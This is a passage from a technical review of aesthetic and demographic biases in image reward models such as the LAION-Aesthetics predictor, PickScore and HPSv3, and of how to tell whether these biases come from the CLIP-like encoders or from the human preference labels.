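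| ResNet-50 | CLIP's captioned images | 400 million | 0.674 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M captioned images | 15 million | 0.662 |
| ResNet-50 | Conceptual 12M captioned images | 12 million | 0.623 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k object labels | 14 million | 0.554 |

The first CLIP probe has only 768 weights, one per feature, yet it comes close to the 0.731 that Hentschel and colleagues got by retraining the whole encoder on the votes. It also beats an ImageNet encoder that they retrained in full (0.660). The amount of training data doesn't explain CLIP's advantage, since the encoders trained on 12 and 15 million captioned images also do better than the one trained on 14 million object labels. But those datasets differ in their pictures as well as their text. YFCC-15M comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose pictures resemble photography contest entries more than pictures from a catalogue of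 objects do.

In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) used ridge regression to predict beauty ratings from the features of 180 vision networks, none of which had been trained on feelings or taste. Their main image set was OASIS, which contains 900 images of people, animals, objects and scenes, with beauty ratings from 751 people. For the average object-recognition network trained on ImageNet, predictions correlated with the group's average ratings at 0.746, closer than 74% of individual raters came. Networks trained on ImageNet without category labels did as well as those trained with them. Learning from images still mattered, because no network with random weights beat its trained counterpart.

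CLIP ViT-L/14, the version used by the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, did better still. Averaged over ratings of beauty, pleasantness and arousal, it accounted for 87% of the variation not due to disagreement among raters, compared with 73% for the best image-only network. To find out whether captions were responsible, Conwell and colleagues compared networks that Facebook had trained on the same 15 million images, some with captions and some without. Training on captions alone beat training on images alone by about four percentage points in the small and large networks, but not at all in the medium one. Combining the two methods helped more, adding 12 points over captions alone in the large network. OpenAI's CLIP of the same size scored another 12 points higher, which suggests that its much larger set of training images also matters.

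CLIP's advantage has held up in newer tests. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) reports that a CLIP encoder with a trained head best predicted people's ratings of art, fashion and landscapes on average, with a correlation of 0.706. The best of three commercial language models, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.591 when prompted without example ratings, lower than even the ImageNet encoders with trained heads.

### Encoding beauty and valuing it

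A successful probe shows that the features contain the information needed to predict ratings, but not that the encoder favours the pictures people find beautiful. Multiplying every rating by −1 and refitting the probe would flip the sign of every weight, and the new probe would predict ugliness exactly as well as the old one predicted beauty. The features would be unchanged, so which end of the probe's scale counts as good depends only on the ratings. In the comparison with phrases, the direction is fixed before the ratings are used, so reversing them would change Hentschel and colleagues' correlation from 0.435 to −0.435.

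Conwell and colleagues studied networks trained only on images, without text. These networks output nothing that could count as a preference, but a probe can predict beauty ratings from their features. The probe was fitted to ratings from 751 people, which determined which features it associated with beauty.

Liu and Wagemans (2026), in *From Concepts to Judgments*, built a scorer that identifies visual concepts separately from deciding how they affect the score. For each concept, such as the rule of thirds (a guideline for placing the subject off-centre), they collect pictures that show it and pictures that don't, then train a linear classifier to distinguish them using frozen CLIP features, φ(*x*). The classifier's weights, which can be learned from as few as 100 examples, give a direction *c* for that concept. A picture's value on the concept is its projection onto that direction, φ(*x*)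 · *c* / ‖*c*‖². A regression on human ratings then sets how much each concept raises or lowers the score. If the raters disliked symmetry, it would lower the score, but its direction in CLIP would stay the same.

The same image features can be used to predict many different people's tastes. In *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) sampled 200 people from a dataset of photographs and 200 from a dataset of artworks. They took features from unmodified vision-language models (language models that accept images) and used them to fit a separate linear formula to each person's ratings of up to 100 pictures. These formulas predicted individual tastes substantially better than prompting the models for a score.

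An encoder may still make common tastes easier to learn than unusual ones. When Conwell and colleagues fitted probes to individual raters, the average correlation for beauty was 0.43, ranging from −0.08 for the least predictable rater to 0.67 for the most. People whose ratings resembled the group's were much easier to predict, although everyone had rated about the same number of pictures. An encoder with this property would tilt a reward model towards majority taste even if the labels gave every taste equal weight. However, careless rating could also explain the pattern, because people who rated carelessly would agree less with the group and be harder to predict.

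Newer reward models built on vision-language models can also favour a particular look more strongly in their answers than a probe of their features does. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) compares such models' answers about a photograph's quality with the output of a probe on their last layer. In at least four of the five models tested, the answer followed the LAION aesthetic score more closely than the probe did, after controlling for human quality ratings. The analysis was exploratory, and it doesn't identify the source of this preference because the LAION score is itself built on CLIP and human ratings.

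### Brightness, colour, symmetry and style

CLIP clearly represents brightness and colour. Wang and colleagues edited 200 photographs with software, changing brightness, colourfulness, noise or sharpness one at a time to isolate the effect of each. CLIP's score for "bright photo" against "dark photo" rose with brightness, and "colorful photo" against "dull photo" worked just as well for colour. But these phrases name the property being tested, so the results show that CLIP can detect brightness, not that it counts brightness as good. Scoring the same edited pictures with "good photo" and "bad photo" would have tested that, but Wang and colleagues do not report doing so.

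Some direct evidence suggests that CLIP links vivid colour with praise. Hentschel and colleagues used CLIP to steer an image generator towards phrases beginning "a outstanding picture of" or "a horrible picture of". The "outstanding" versions had more vivid colours and more contrast. However, the paper shows only three prompts, and the generator could have contributed to the effect.

For finer properties, Ryu and Yanaka fitted probes to AADB, a photograph dataset with human scores for 11 attributes. The table gives rank correlations for DINOv3, an encoder that learns from images without captions, and for Qwen3-VL 8B, a vision-language model. (The Qwen figures come from its language layers, so they are not purely those of a vision encoder.)

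| Attribute | DINOv3, ViT-L/16 | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid colour | 0.685 | 0.696 |
| Colour harmony | 0.482 | 0.515 |
| Repetition | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| Lighting | 0.436 | 0.490 |
| Symmetry | 0.313 | 0.307 |
| Rule of thirds | 0.230 | 0.266 |
| Overall score | 0.666 | 0.720 |

A reward model built on encoders like these could learn to favour vivid colour from labels more easily than symmetry, because a simple head can predict colour much more accurately. Symmetry's low figure is partly due to the data. Ryu and Yanaka note that the attributes with low correlations also have sparse labels, which leaves a probe little to learn from. Lighting in AADB means good lighting rather than brightness, so that row already mixes a visual property with a judgment about it.

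Other work on symmetry examines perception, not taste. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests whether 25 encoders, including CLIP, treat symmetrical regions as objects and asymmetrical ones as background, as people tend to. It trains probes to separate object from background in photographs, then applies them to images of four columns, two symmetrical and two not. The probes showed clear biases towards enclosed and convex shapes but none towards symmetrical ones. *CLIPSym* (2025) gets CLIP to detect symmetry, but only after adapting it for the task. Nobody appears to have tested whether an unmodified encoder places symmetrical pictures closer to "good photo". If a reward model favours symmetry, these studies give little reason to attribute that to the encoder, but they don't rule it out.

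CLIP also represents broader differences in style and mood. Wang and colleagues used it to sort AVA photographs by opposed pairs such as complex and simple, natural and synthetic, or new and old. They then showed people two pictures and asked, for example, which was more complex, and CLIP's choice matched theirs about 80% of the time. As with brightness, this measures whether CLIP can tell complex pictures from simple ones and not which it scores as better. Faces are similar. In a second set of pictures that Conwell and colleagues used, ImageNet-trained networks predicted the appeal of faces with a correlation of 0.88, higher than for any other kind of picture in that set, and of artworks with only 0.45. A head on such features would have little trouble learning to reward attractive faces if the labels did. (People also disagreed more about the artworks, which limits how well any model can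 predict them.)

A more systematic approach would be to list an encoder's internal concepts and measure how much each one contributes to the score. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for making the list. They re-express an encoder's features as many units, few of which are active for any one picture, in the hope that each unit stands for something recognisable. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) extracted over 120 concepts from CLIP this way and used them to search for images and to study bias on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. No published study seems to have used the method to measure which concepts raise CLIP's similarity to "good photo", or how their influence changes when preference training turns CLIP into PickScore.

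### Why CLIP similarity can look indifferent to beauty

Wu and colleagues appear to contradict all this in the first Human Preference Score paper, where they say that the CLIP score is not sensitive to an image's aesthetics. Their main evidence is a plot of CLIP scores against those of their own preference model, for pictures that Stable Diffusion made from ordinary image captions. The two scores rise together, but the example pictures suggest that CLIP responds more to whether the content matches the caption, and the preference model more to how good the picture looks. They did not vary any visual property on its own, so the plot can't rule out a smaller aesthetic effect on the CLIP score.

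CLIP and the LAION predictor each had to pick the image that a user had chosen, usually out of four. CLIP was right 32.9% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guessing and 42.0% for human participants. The LAION predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, was right 31.4% of the time, so looks evidently matter to users. CLIP's result could come from matching images to the prompt, judging their looks, or both.

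The two findings are compatible because they use different text. Wang and colleagues and Hentschel and colleagues compare the picture with words of praise, while the CLIP score compares it with the prompt. A caption such as "a man riding a horse" contains no praise, so its vector is unlikely to point towards "outstanding picture", and a beautiful photograph of the scene may score no higher than a dull one. If the prompt ends in "trending on artstation", CLIP would give polished pictures a higher score, but this isn't an aesthetic bias, because the user asked for polish. Hentschel and colleagues describe how early AI artists added such phrases to exploit links between text and attractive images in CLIP's training data.

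PickScore and HPSv2 start out as CLIP similarity scores, so their initial aesthetic bias probably varies with the prompt. CLIP already links praise with vivid colour, but a plain prompt may barely use that link. Preference training could make the link affect the score for every prompt by moving the text vectors towards "outstanding", without changing how CLIP represents pictures. Wang and colleagues showed that adjusting text vectors alone can have a large effect. They kept CLIP's weights fixed and used the KonIQ ratings to tune only the vectors for their two phrases, which raised the correlation from 0.695 to 0.895.

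### The LAION-Aesthetics predictor

The LAION-Aesthetics predictor is a widely used linear probe, a small head on frozen CLIP features. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, released it in 2022, and *Personalize at Test Time* (October 2026) still uses it to measure aesthetic appeal. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) describes the head as a multilayer perceptron with linear layers, which may be why other papers call it both a perceptron and linear. If there is nothing nonlinear between the layers, they amount to a single weighted sum.

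Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor on three collections. They mainly compared images above and below a score of 6.5, a threshold that researchers often use to select high-quality images. The first collection was LAION's aesthetics dataset, about 1.2 billion captioned web images that the predictor had scored at 4.5 or more. Only about 625,000 reach 6.5. Images whose captions mention women were more likely than average to score that high, and images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. A large share of these high-scoring images also came from sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px.

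The second collection was 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Of these, 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints and 26 watercolours. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two Japanese printmakers known for landscapes, made 55 of the 177. No work from the museum's African, Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman departments reached the threshold. However, many works in those departments are objects, and the predictor also scored European sculpture and decorative arts low (one image out of 37,709 reached 6.5). The museum data therefore mix a preference for some cultures with a preference for flat pictures over photographs of objects.

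The third collection, 81,444 images from the online art encyclopedia WikiArt, avoids most of that problem because it consists mainly of modern Western art.

| WikiArt group | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 646 |
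| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 634 |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 12 |
| Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0 |

Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that scored 6.5 or above. Of the 384 pictures by Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, who both painted Paris streets, 376 scored that high, compared with one of Picasso's 762. Cortès and Blanchard could account for as much as 70% of the high-scoring cityscapes, so the counts at 6.5 partly reflect high scores for one very particular kind of picture. The medians are more reliable and show the same pattern.

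Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor measures photorealism more than aesthetic quality. That description may be too narrow. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) claims that the predictor also gives disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots. The evidence is weak, because the report illustrates the claim with only a handful of images and presents a rival scorer. But tests on the museum's collection and WikiArt would not have revealed a bias towards anime.

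### What the ratings explain and what CLIP might

Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's training data through code repositories, blog posts and an unlisted YouTube video. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and chose its design and mix of data largely by looking at the results. The ratings came from three sources:

| Source | Images | Median ratings per image | Who rated |
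|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 201 | members of an English-language photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

About 60% of the training images were contest photographs, which fits the high scores for realistic scenes. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions consists of AI-generated images, and its 50 most active raters supplied 87% of its ratings. According to its documentation, these raters lean towards fantasy and "nerdy" tastes, which would fit the high scores for anime.

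AVA's voters also judged each photograph by how well it suited its contest's theme, and contests on themes such as fear received lower votes overall. The predictor was trained on the average votes without the themes, so it could have learned to give frightening pictures lower scores.

The history matches the predictor's tastes, which makes the ratings a plausible source of them, but this isn't experimental evidence. Taylor and colleagues, following the anthropologist Nick Seaver, say an audit can't establish how a bias came about, which is why they looked into the predictor's history. But they argue from who the raters were rather than from the scores they gave. One could test the explanation for women, for instance, by checking whether AVA's voters rated photographs of women higher than comparable photographs of men. Captions also leave much uncontrolled, because pictures with "woman" in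 the caption may differ from pictures with "man" in lighting, setting and purpose.

The predictor's head applies weights learned from the ratings to features from CLIP. It doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so the predictor can't have inherited that encoder's direction from "bad photo" to "good photo". For kinds of pictures that people rated in large numbers, such as landscape photographs, the ratings probably determine most of the score.

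CLIP has more influence on the scores of pictures unlike any that the raters saw. For example, few contest photographs show an Egyptian amulet on a grey background, so the amulet's score depends on which rated pictures CLIP places it near. If those are product shots that voters found boring, the amulet gets a low score. An encoder that grouped it with sculpture or jewellery might lead to a higher score from the same ratings, so the low score would be at least partly an inherited bias. The museum results could include a good deal of this inherited bias.

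Separating the two would require fitting the same ratings on a different encoder and repeating the audit. Hentschel and colleagues did the first step by fitting AVA's votes on both CLIP and an ImageNet encoder. The regression on ImageNet features relied mainly on a single feature, while the one on CLIP features spread its weight over many. The same votes thus produced quite different scorers, but Hentschel and colleagues compared only their accuracy, not which subjects and styles each favoured.

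## Comparing reward models with the encoders they grew from

*EditReward* (2025) introduces a reward model for edited images that sometimes gives inflated scores to results that are too bright or saturated. Its developers think the model probably inherited this bias from pretraining. Guo and colleagues instead think that demographic biases come mainly from pretraining data, while aesthetic biases come from the human preferences that developers deliberately build in afterwards. Studying only the finished models can't show which explanation is right, because either could produce the same scores.

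One way to trace a bias is to give the same pictures to the reward model and to its encoder from before preference training. If the original encoder already scores vivid pictures higher, the reward model may have inherited that bias. If the bias appears only after preference training, it more likely came from the labels or the training procedure.

Comparing a reward model with its original encoder shows when a bias appeared, which is only a clue to where it came from. Annotators who like vivid colour could have taught the reward model to favour it even if the encoder had been neutral, so finding the bias in both doesn't prove that the reward model inherited it. A bias that is absent from the encoder can still depend on it, because training tends to pick up the encoder's most prominent features first.

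### Prompts that ask for flaws

Guo and colleagues took 300 captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and had a language model rewrite them to ask for qualities that people normally mark down, such as dull colour, blur or poor lighting. For each caption, they randomly drew two to four of 12 dimensions from VisionReward's rating guidelines and gave the language model the guidelines' description of a bad rating on each. Image generators then made one picture from the original caption (the conventional picture) and one from the rewritten prompt (the requested picture). Each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt.

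Generators sometimes fail to produce the flaws, so the requested picture isn't always the right answer. Guo and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-VL-235B, the language model that had written the prompts, judge which picture followed the rewritten prompt better, and they dropped the ties. Its ratings agreed well with human raters' (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Scorer | Built on | Accuracy | AUROC |
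|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | no preference training | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L | no preference training | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| HPS (first version) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| MPS | CLIP | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.381 | 0.385 |

CLIP and BLIP, the two models without preference training, did best, and HPSv3 did worse than chance. In one pair, the prompt asked for poor lighting and a background without detail, but HPSv3 gave the picture with those flaws 0.17 and the conventional picture 11.56. Because CLIP and BLIP could identify the requested pictures, Guo and colleagues conclude that the prompts were not too complex for such models and that preference training had biased the others.

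The accuracy figures need some care, because the requested picture was nearly always the right answer. Guo and colleagues don't give the proportion, but their F1 scores reveal it. For these pairs,

F1 = 2*T* / (2*T* + *E*)

where *T* is the share of pairs in which the scorer and the judge both chose the requested picture, and *E* is the share of errors. CLIP-L has an F1 of 0.954 and an error rate of 0.087, which gives a *T* of about 0.90. The judge must therefore have chosen the requested picture in roughly nine pairs out of ten or more. The same calculation for ImageReward puts the upper limit at about 93%.

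A rule that always picked the requested picture would score between 90% and 93%, about the same as CLIP-L. It would beat GPT-5-Chat, a much more capable model that Guo and colleagues included as a check. GPT-5-Chat agreed with the judge 85.3% of the time, with its ties counted as votes for the conventional picture. With classes this unbalanced, BLIP-L's accuracy of 0.965 should give an F1 of about 0.98, but its reported F1 is 0.972, so one of the two reported figures is probably slightly off.

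Even so, HPSv3 scored the conventional picture higher in most of the same pairs. But CLIP-L's accuracy shows only that it usually scores the picture made from the prompt higher, not that it can detect when a generator has ignored the prompt.

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is fairer in this respect. Take one pair in which the judge chose the requested picture and another in which it chose the conventional one. AUROC is the chance that the requested picture's score, minus the conventional picture's, is higher in the first pair than in the second, so 0.5 means guessing. AUROC ranks the scorers almost as accuracy does, and CLIP-L's 0.810 shows that it detects some of the failures. But that figure may rest on few examples. If the test had one pair for each caption, the conventional picture was the right answer in only 20 to 30 pairs.

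HPSv3's 0.385 means it favoured the requested picture more when the judge thought that picture had not followed the prompt, probably because a failed attempt at an ugly picture looks fairly conventional. HPSv3 appears to penalise flaws more when the generator succeeds in producing them.

### Mismatched baselines

Most of these reward models started from an encoder other than CLIP-L. According to *ReNO* (2024), PickScore and HPSv2.1 both use OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14. That network is larger than CLIP-L and was trained on different web data. The drop from CLIP-L's 0.913 to HPSv2.1's 0.565 therefore combines the effect of preference training with any effect of the different encoder.

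The closest match in the table is between CLIP-L and the first HPS. The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) notes that HPS was fine-tuned from CLIP ViT-L/14. Accuracy falls from 0.913 for CLIP-L to 0.835 for HPS, and AUROC falls from 0.810 to 0.650. Preference training seems to have lowered performance here, but by much less than the figures for HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 suggest.

ImageReward is built on BLIP but replaces BLIP's matching score with a new head, so the drop from 0.965 to 0.762 is between different heads on related features.

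The gap matters most for HPSv3, which shows the clearest aesthetic bias. Its base model, Qwen2-VL-7B, isn't among the baselines and could easily have had biases before preference training. *HPSv3* compares Qwen2-VL-7B with a smaller Qwen model and CLIP ViT-H/14, but only on accuracy after preference training. Qwen2-VL-7B has no built-in preference score, but researchers could ask it which of two pictures fits a prompt better and use the probabilities of its answers as a score.

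PickScore and HPSv2.1 started from the same encoder, yet PickScore was right 85.1% of the time and HPSv2.1 only 56.5%. Their shared starting point can't explain that difference by itself, so the labels or the training procedure must have contributed. This is the most secure conclusion from the table because it doesn't depend on a baseline.

### How matching the prompt can hide a taste

Guo and colleagues' task tests how well models match pictures to text, which is what CLIP learned to do in training. An encoder could favour vivid colour and still pass easily. Suppose a prompt asks for dull colours, and the encoder gives the dull picture 2 points for matching the prompt but subtracts 0.5 for dullness. The dull picture still wins by 1.5 points, so the task doesn't reveal the encoder's bias towards vivid colour.

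Now suppose preference training weakens the encoder's response to the request, so that matching it earns only 0.4 points, but leaves the bias towards vivid colour unchanged. The choice flips, and the vivid picture wins by 0.1. The bias is exactly what pretraining left, but the flip makes it look as though preference training created it.

Training on the HPSv2 labels may well have weakened the model's response to style requests to some extent. The labeling guidelines put appeal ahead of fit to the prompt, and the prompts had lost many of their style words, so the labels did little to reinforce that response.

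However, a weaker response to the prompt can't fully explain HPSv3's result. A scorer unaffected by the prompt and without any aesthetic bias would be right about half the time, but HPSv3 was right in only 38.1% of pairs. It must favour something about the conventional pictures, whichever stage of training introduced that bias.

Guo and colleagues also scored the pictures against the original captions, which don't ask for any flaws. With pictures from the generator Flux Dev, HPSv3 scored the flawed ones 3.17 points lower on average, and with pictures from Google's Nano Banana, 9.35 points lower. HPSv2 and ImageReward scored them lower too. The paper gives no such figures for CLIP, although they would be more useful here than its accuracy on the rewritten prompts. A plain caption gives CLIP no reason to reward the flaws, so a taste for conventional pictures would have a better chance of showing.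 (Some of the drop would be deserved, because blur or darkness can hide what the caption describes.)

### Angry faces and real paintings

A separate test by Guo and colleagues keeps more of the picture fixed. They used Nano Banana to generate pictures of happy people, then to edit each one to show anger, fear or sadness, with the aim of changing nothing else. The prompt described the negative emotion, so a scorer was correct if it ranked the edited picture higher.

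| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

HPSv3 scored the happy face higher in 81% of the anger pairs, even though the prompt described anger. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a bias against negative emotions. They are probably right, but the happy picture was always the original and the negative one an edited copy. If editing slightly damaged the pictures, a model sensitive to image quality would score the happy face higher for that reason. Editing some original angry faces into happy ones would separate the two explanations.

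The test has the same weakness as the one with rewritten prompts when used as evidence of where the bias came from. BLIP is a reasonable comparison for ImageReward, which fell to about chance on anger and fear, but the results don't include CLIP, which HPSv2 was built on, or Qwen2-VL-7B.

The version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning adds tests on real pictures. With captions written by a language model, about 10,000 paintings from the art dataset LAPIS averaged 5.86 on HPSv3. That would put them tenth of 12 on HPSv3's August 2025 leaderboard of image generators, but the ranking is hard to interpret because the generators' pictures had different prompts.

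To check that models of this kind could recognise what was in the paintings, Guo and colleagues also ran BLIP on them. Its average matching score was 0.996 with the right captions and 0.086 with shuffled ones. They conclude that reward models recognise what is in the paintings but penalise them for departing from mainstream taste. BLIP's scores do show that the captions fit, but they can't rule out an aesthetic bias in BLIP, because an average so close to the maximum of 1 leaves almost no room for one style to score higher than another.

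The test with deliberately degraded photographs gives better evidence of a bias. HPSv3's preference for the clean version was largest, at 13.2 points, for what Guo and colleagues call analog degradation. It was about 8 points each for intentional blur and extreme exposure. But they report this test only for HPSv3, so it can't show whether the bias existed before preference training.

### What a strict before-and-after test needs

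A strict test would compare each reward model with the exact checkpoint it was trained from. This is easy for PickScore and HPSv2, because their starting checkpoint, OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, is public and can already score any picture against a prompt. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) used this encoder, PickScore and HPSv2.1 in turn as the reward for fine-tuning a generator. All three made the pictures more realistic and detailed, though the gains with the plain encoder were limited. Some of the push towards detail may therefore exist before preference training, but the fine-tuning method could also have produced it.

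The prompt should not mention the property under test, so that differences in how well the pictures match the prompt can't hide an aesthetic preference. The pictures should be counterfactual pairs, such as a photograph and a brighter copy of it. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) uses such pairs to measure how four scorers respond to blur, rotated hues, and changes to skin lightness and background. The LAION predictor penalised all four kinds of edit and HPSv2 penalised none. PickScore penalised three, but it gave strongly blurred pictures higher scores. Few people would have guessed this from PickScore's accuracy, and it could have come from CLIP or from the labels. The study didn't test an unmodified encoder, which would have helped to identify the source.

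Scores from before and after training also need a common scale. If training doubles every score difference between pictures, the difference due to brightness doubles too, even though brightness matters no more than before relative to other features. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation removes this change in scale.

Finally, the test should measure the bias at several points during training, because the first and last measurements alone would miss a bias that training removed and then recreated. If a preference for bright pictures is strong at the start and shrinks steadily, it probably came from the encoder, whereas one that starts at zero and grows more likely came from the labels or the training procedure.

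*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* shows how to do this with language models. The researchers trained reward models from a Llama and a Gemma base with identical settings, saved a copy every 1,000 steps, and had each copy score every token in its vocabulary. They also varied the amount of preference data, from about 13,000 comparisons to 106,000. Doing the same for an image reward model should take little compute, since the training runs for PickScore and HPSv2 were short.

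No published study appears to have combined all of these steps for an aesthetic property. Mannering and colleagues come fairly close with faces, editing one attribute at a time under neutral captions. They find that attractiveness has the strongest link to the score in four preference models but not in CLIP.

### A before-and-after comparison on gender

The closest thing to a strict test measures a demographic bias rather than an aesthetic one. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with three reward models derived from it. They used the generator FLUX to make 100 pictures for each combination of gender (male or female), ethnic group (seven) and activity (42). The scoring prompts gave the ethnicity and the activity but not the gender, as in "An East Asian person is baking cookies". Cai and colleagues standardised each model's scores and subtracted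 the women's average from the men's.

| Scorer | Men minus women, in standard deviations | Change from CLIP | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | – | – |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | +0.68 | below 0.001 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.62 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.41 |

HPSv2.0's strong preference for men is absent from CLIP, so it probably arose in preference training. The labels are consistent with this, since annotators of HPSv2's dataset chose the picture of a man over that of a woman more often than the reverse for 18 of the 26 activities with enough data.

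Cai and colleagues also say that PickScore's slight preference for women matches its labels, which favoured women in 11 of 18 activities. That claim is much weaker, because 18 coin tosses give 11 or more heads about a quarter of the time and PickScore's average is statistically indistinguishable from CLIP's. If the preference is real, PickScore may have inherited it from CLIP. The average also combines changes that partly cancel out. Compared with CLIP, PickScore moved 0.25 towards women for pictures of Latino people and 0.20 towards men for pictures of Indian people.

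The study falls short of a strict test in three ways. Cai and colleagues say all three models share CLIP as a base but don't name the checkpoint. They also compare only the start and end of training. Finally, FLUX generated the images of men and women separately, not as counterfactual pairs, so the images may differ in lighting, pose or polish as well as gender.

Cai and colleagues then trained two new reward models from CLIP, using 2.94 million pairs of a man and a woman doing the same thing. They labelled the man as preferred in every pair for the first model, and the woman for the second. CLIP's −0.07 became +1.53 in the first model and −0.74 in the second, so labels can push this bias in either direction. The shift towards men was larger, even though the two sets of labels were exact opposites. CLIP's initial bias can't explain the difference, because it was slightly towards women. Both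 training sets also contained 537,660 pairs without faces from HPSv2's dataset, which may have tilted both models towards men.

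## Experiments that change the encoder or the labels

Researchers could measure how much the encoder and the labels each contribute to an aesthetic bias by training a reward model on every combination of several encoders and several label sets, then measuring that bias in each model. No published experiment appears to do this for images. Some studies vary only the labels or only the encoder, but most of them don't measure aesthetic bias. One study of language reward models comes close to the full design.

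### What a full grid would measure

Take brightness as the example. Software brightens a set of photographs by a fixed amount, and a reward model's taste for brightness is the average rise in its score, in standard deviations. If *t*ᵢⱼ is the taste of the model with encoder *i* and label set *j*, it splits into four parts:

*t*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *c*ᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over the whole grid, *a*ᵢ is how far the average for encoder *i* lies from μ, *b*ⱼ is the same for label set *j*, and *c*ᵢⱼ is whatever remains. The encoders' share of the variation is

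Σ *a*ᵢ² / Σ (*t*ᵢⱼ − μ)²

with both sums running over every cell. Putting *b* or *c* in the numerator gives the share of the labels or of the remainder. Suppose four models came out like this:

| | Label set 1 | Label set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Encoder B | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Changing the encoder shifts the reward model's aesthetic bias by 0.2, and changing the labels shifts it by 0.4. Each factor's share of the variation is proportional to the square of its shift, so the encoder accounts for 20% and the labels for 80%.

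If the taste is 0.4 for encoder A with label set 1 and zero in the other three cells, then encoders, labels and the remainder each account for a third. We would expect this pattern if only the annotators for label set 1 rewarded polish and only encoder A failed to separate polished pictures from bright ones. Chance differences between training runs also end up in the remainder, so each cell needs several runs.

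The shares measure only differences between the models, so the average taste of 0.2 in the table is not attributed to either source. If every encoder in the grid had learned from captioned web images to favour bright pictures, the encoders' share could be near zero even if they passed on a strong bias. Including an encoder with random weights, or one trained on object labels, would help to reveal this. The shares also depend on which encoders and label sets are chosen. Three nearly identical versions of CLIP and three very different label sets, for example, would make the labels look dominant.

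Such an experiment would take about a day and a half on the hardware used to train PickScore, assuming four encoders of PickScore's size, three label sets and three runs for each combination of encoder and labels. Pick-a-Pic, HPSv2's dataset and ImageReward's dataset are all public. Every run should use the same kind of head, the same number of labels and the same rule about which layers to freeze.

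### PickScore and HPSv2

PickScore and HPSv2 are the best-known pair of reward models that share an encoder, but they were trained on different labels. According to *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), HPSv2's annotators judged images generated from COCO captions and DiffusionDB prompts, while PickScore's labels came from users of a web app.

The claim that these two models have opposite aesthetic biases comes from Shen and colleagues, who tested nine reward models by using them to train two inpainting generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. For each prompt and masked image, the generator filled the masked area 16 times from different random seeds. A reward model scored the 16 results, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images became the preferred and rejected images in a training pair.

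The generator then learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which needs no further scores. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ( −β [ (*L*ʷ − *L*ʷ_ref) − (*L*ˡ − *L*ˡ_ref) ] )

*L*ʷ and *L*ˡ are the generator's errors in removing added noise from the preferred and rejected pictures, and "ref" marks the same errors made by an untrained copy. The loss falls as the generator gets better at reconstructing preferred pictures relative to rejected ones. In the main comparison, β was 2,000, training ran for 2,000 steps, and only the reward model differed between runs.

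In the original paper of September 2025, Shen and colleagues inferred the tastes from sample pictures. For the extended version of June 2026, *Follow-Your-Preference++*, they had GPT-4 and, separately, Qwen3-VL rate the finished pictures for brightness, composition and colour. The table shows the average rating after training with HPSv2 minus the average after training with PickScore. The ratings themselves are mostly between 70 and 90.

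| Generator | Rated by | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | GPT-4 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| BrushNet | Qwen3-VL | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | GPT-4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Qwen3-VL | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

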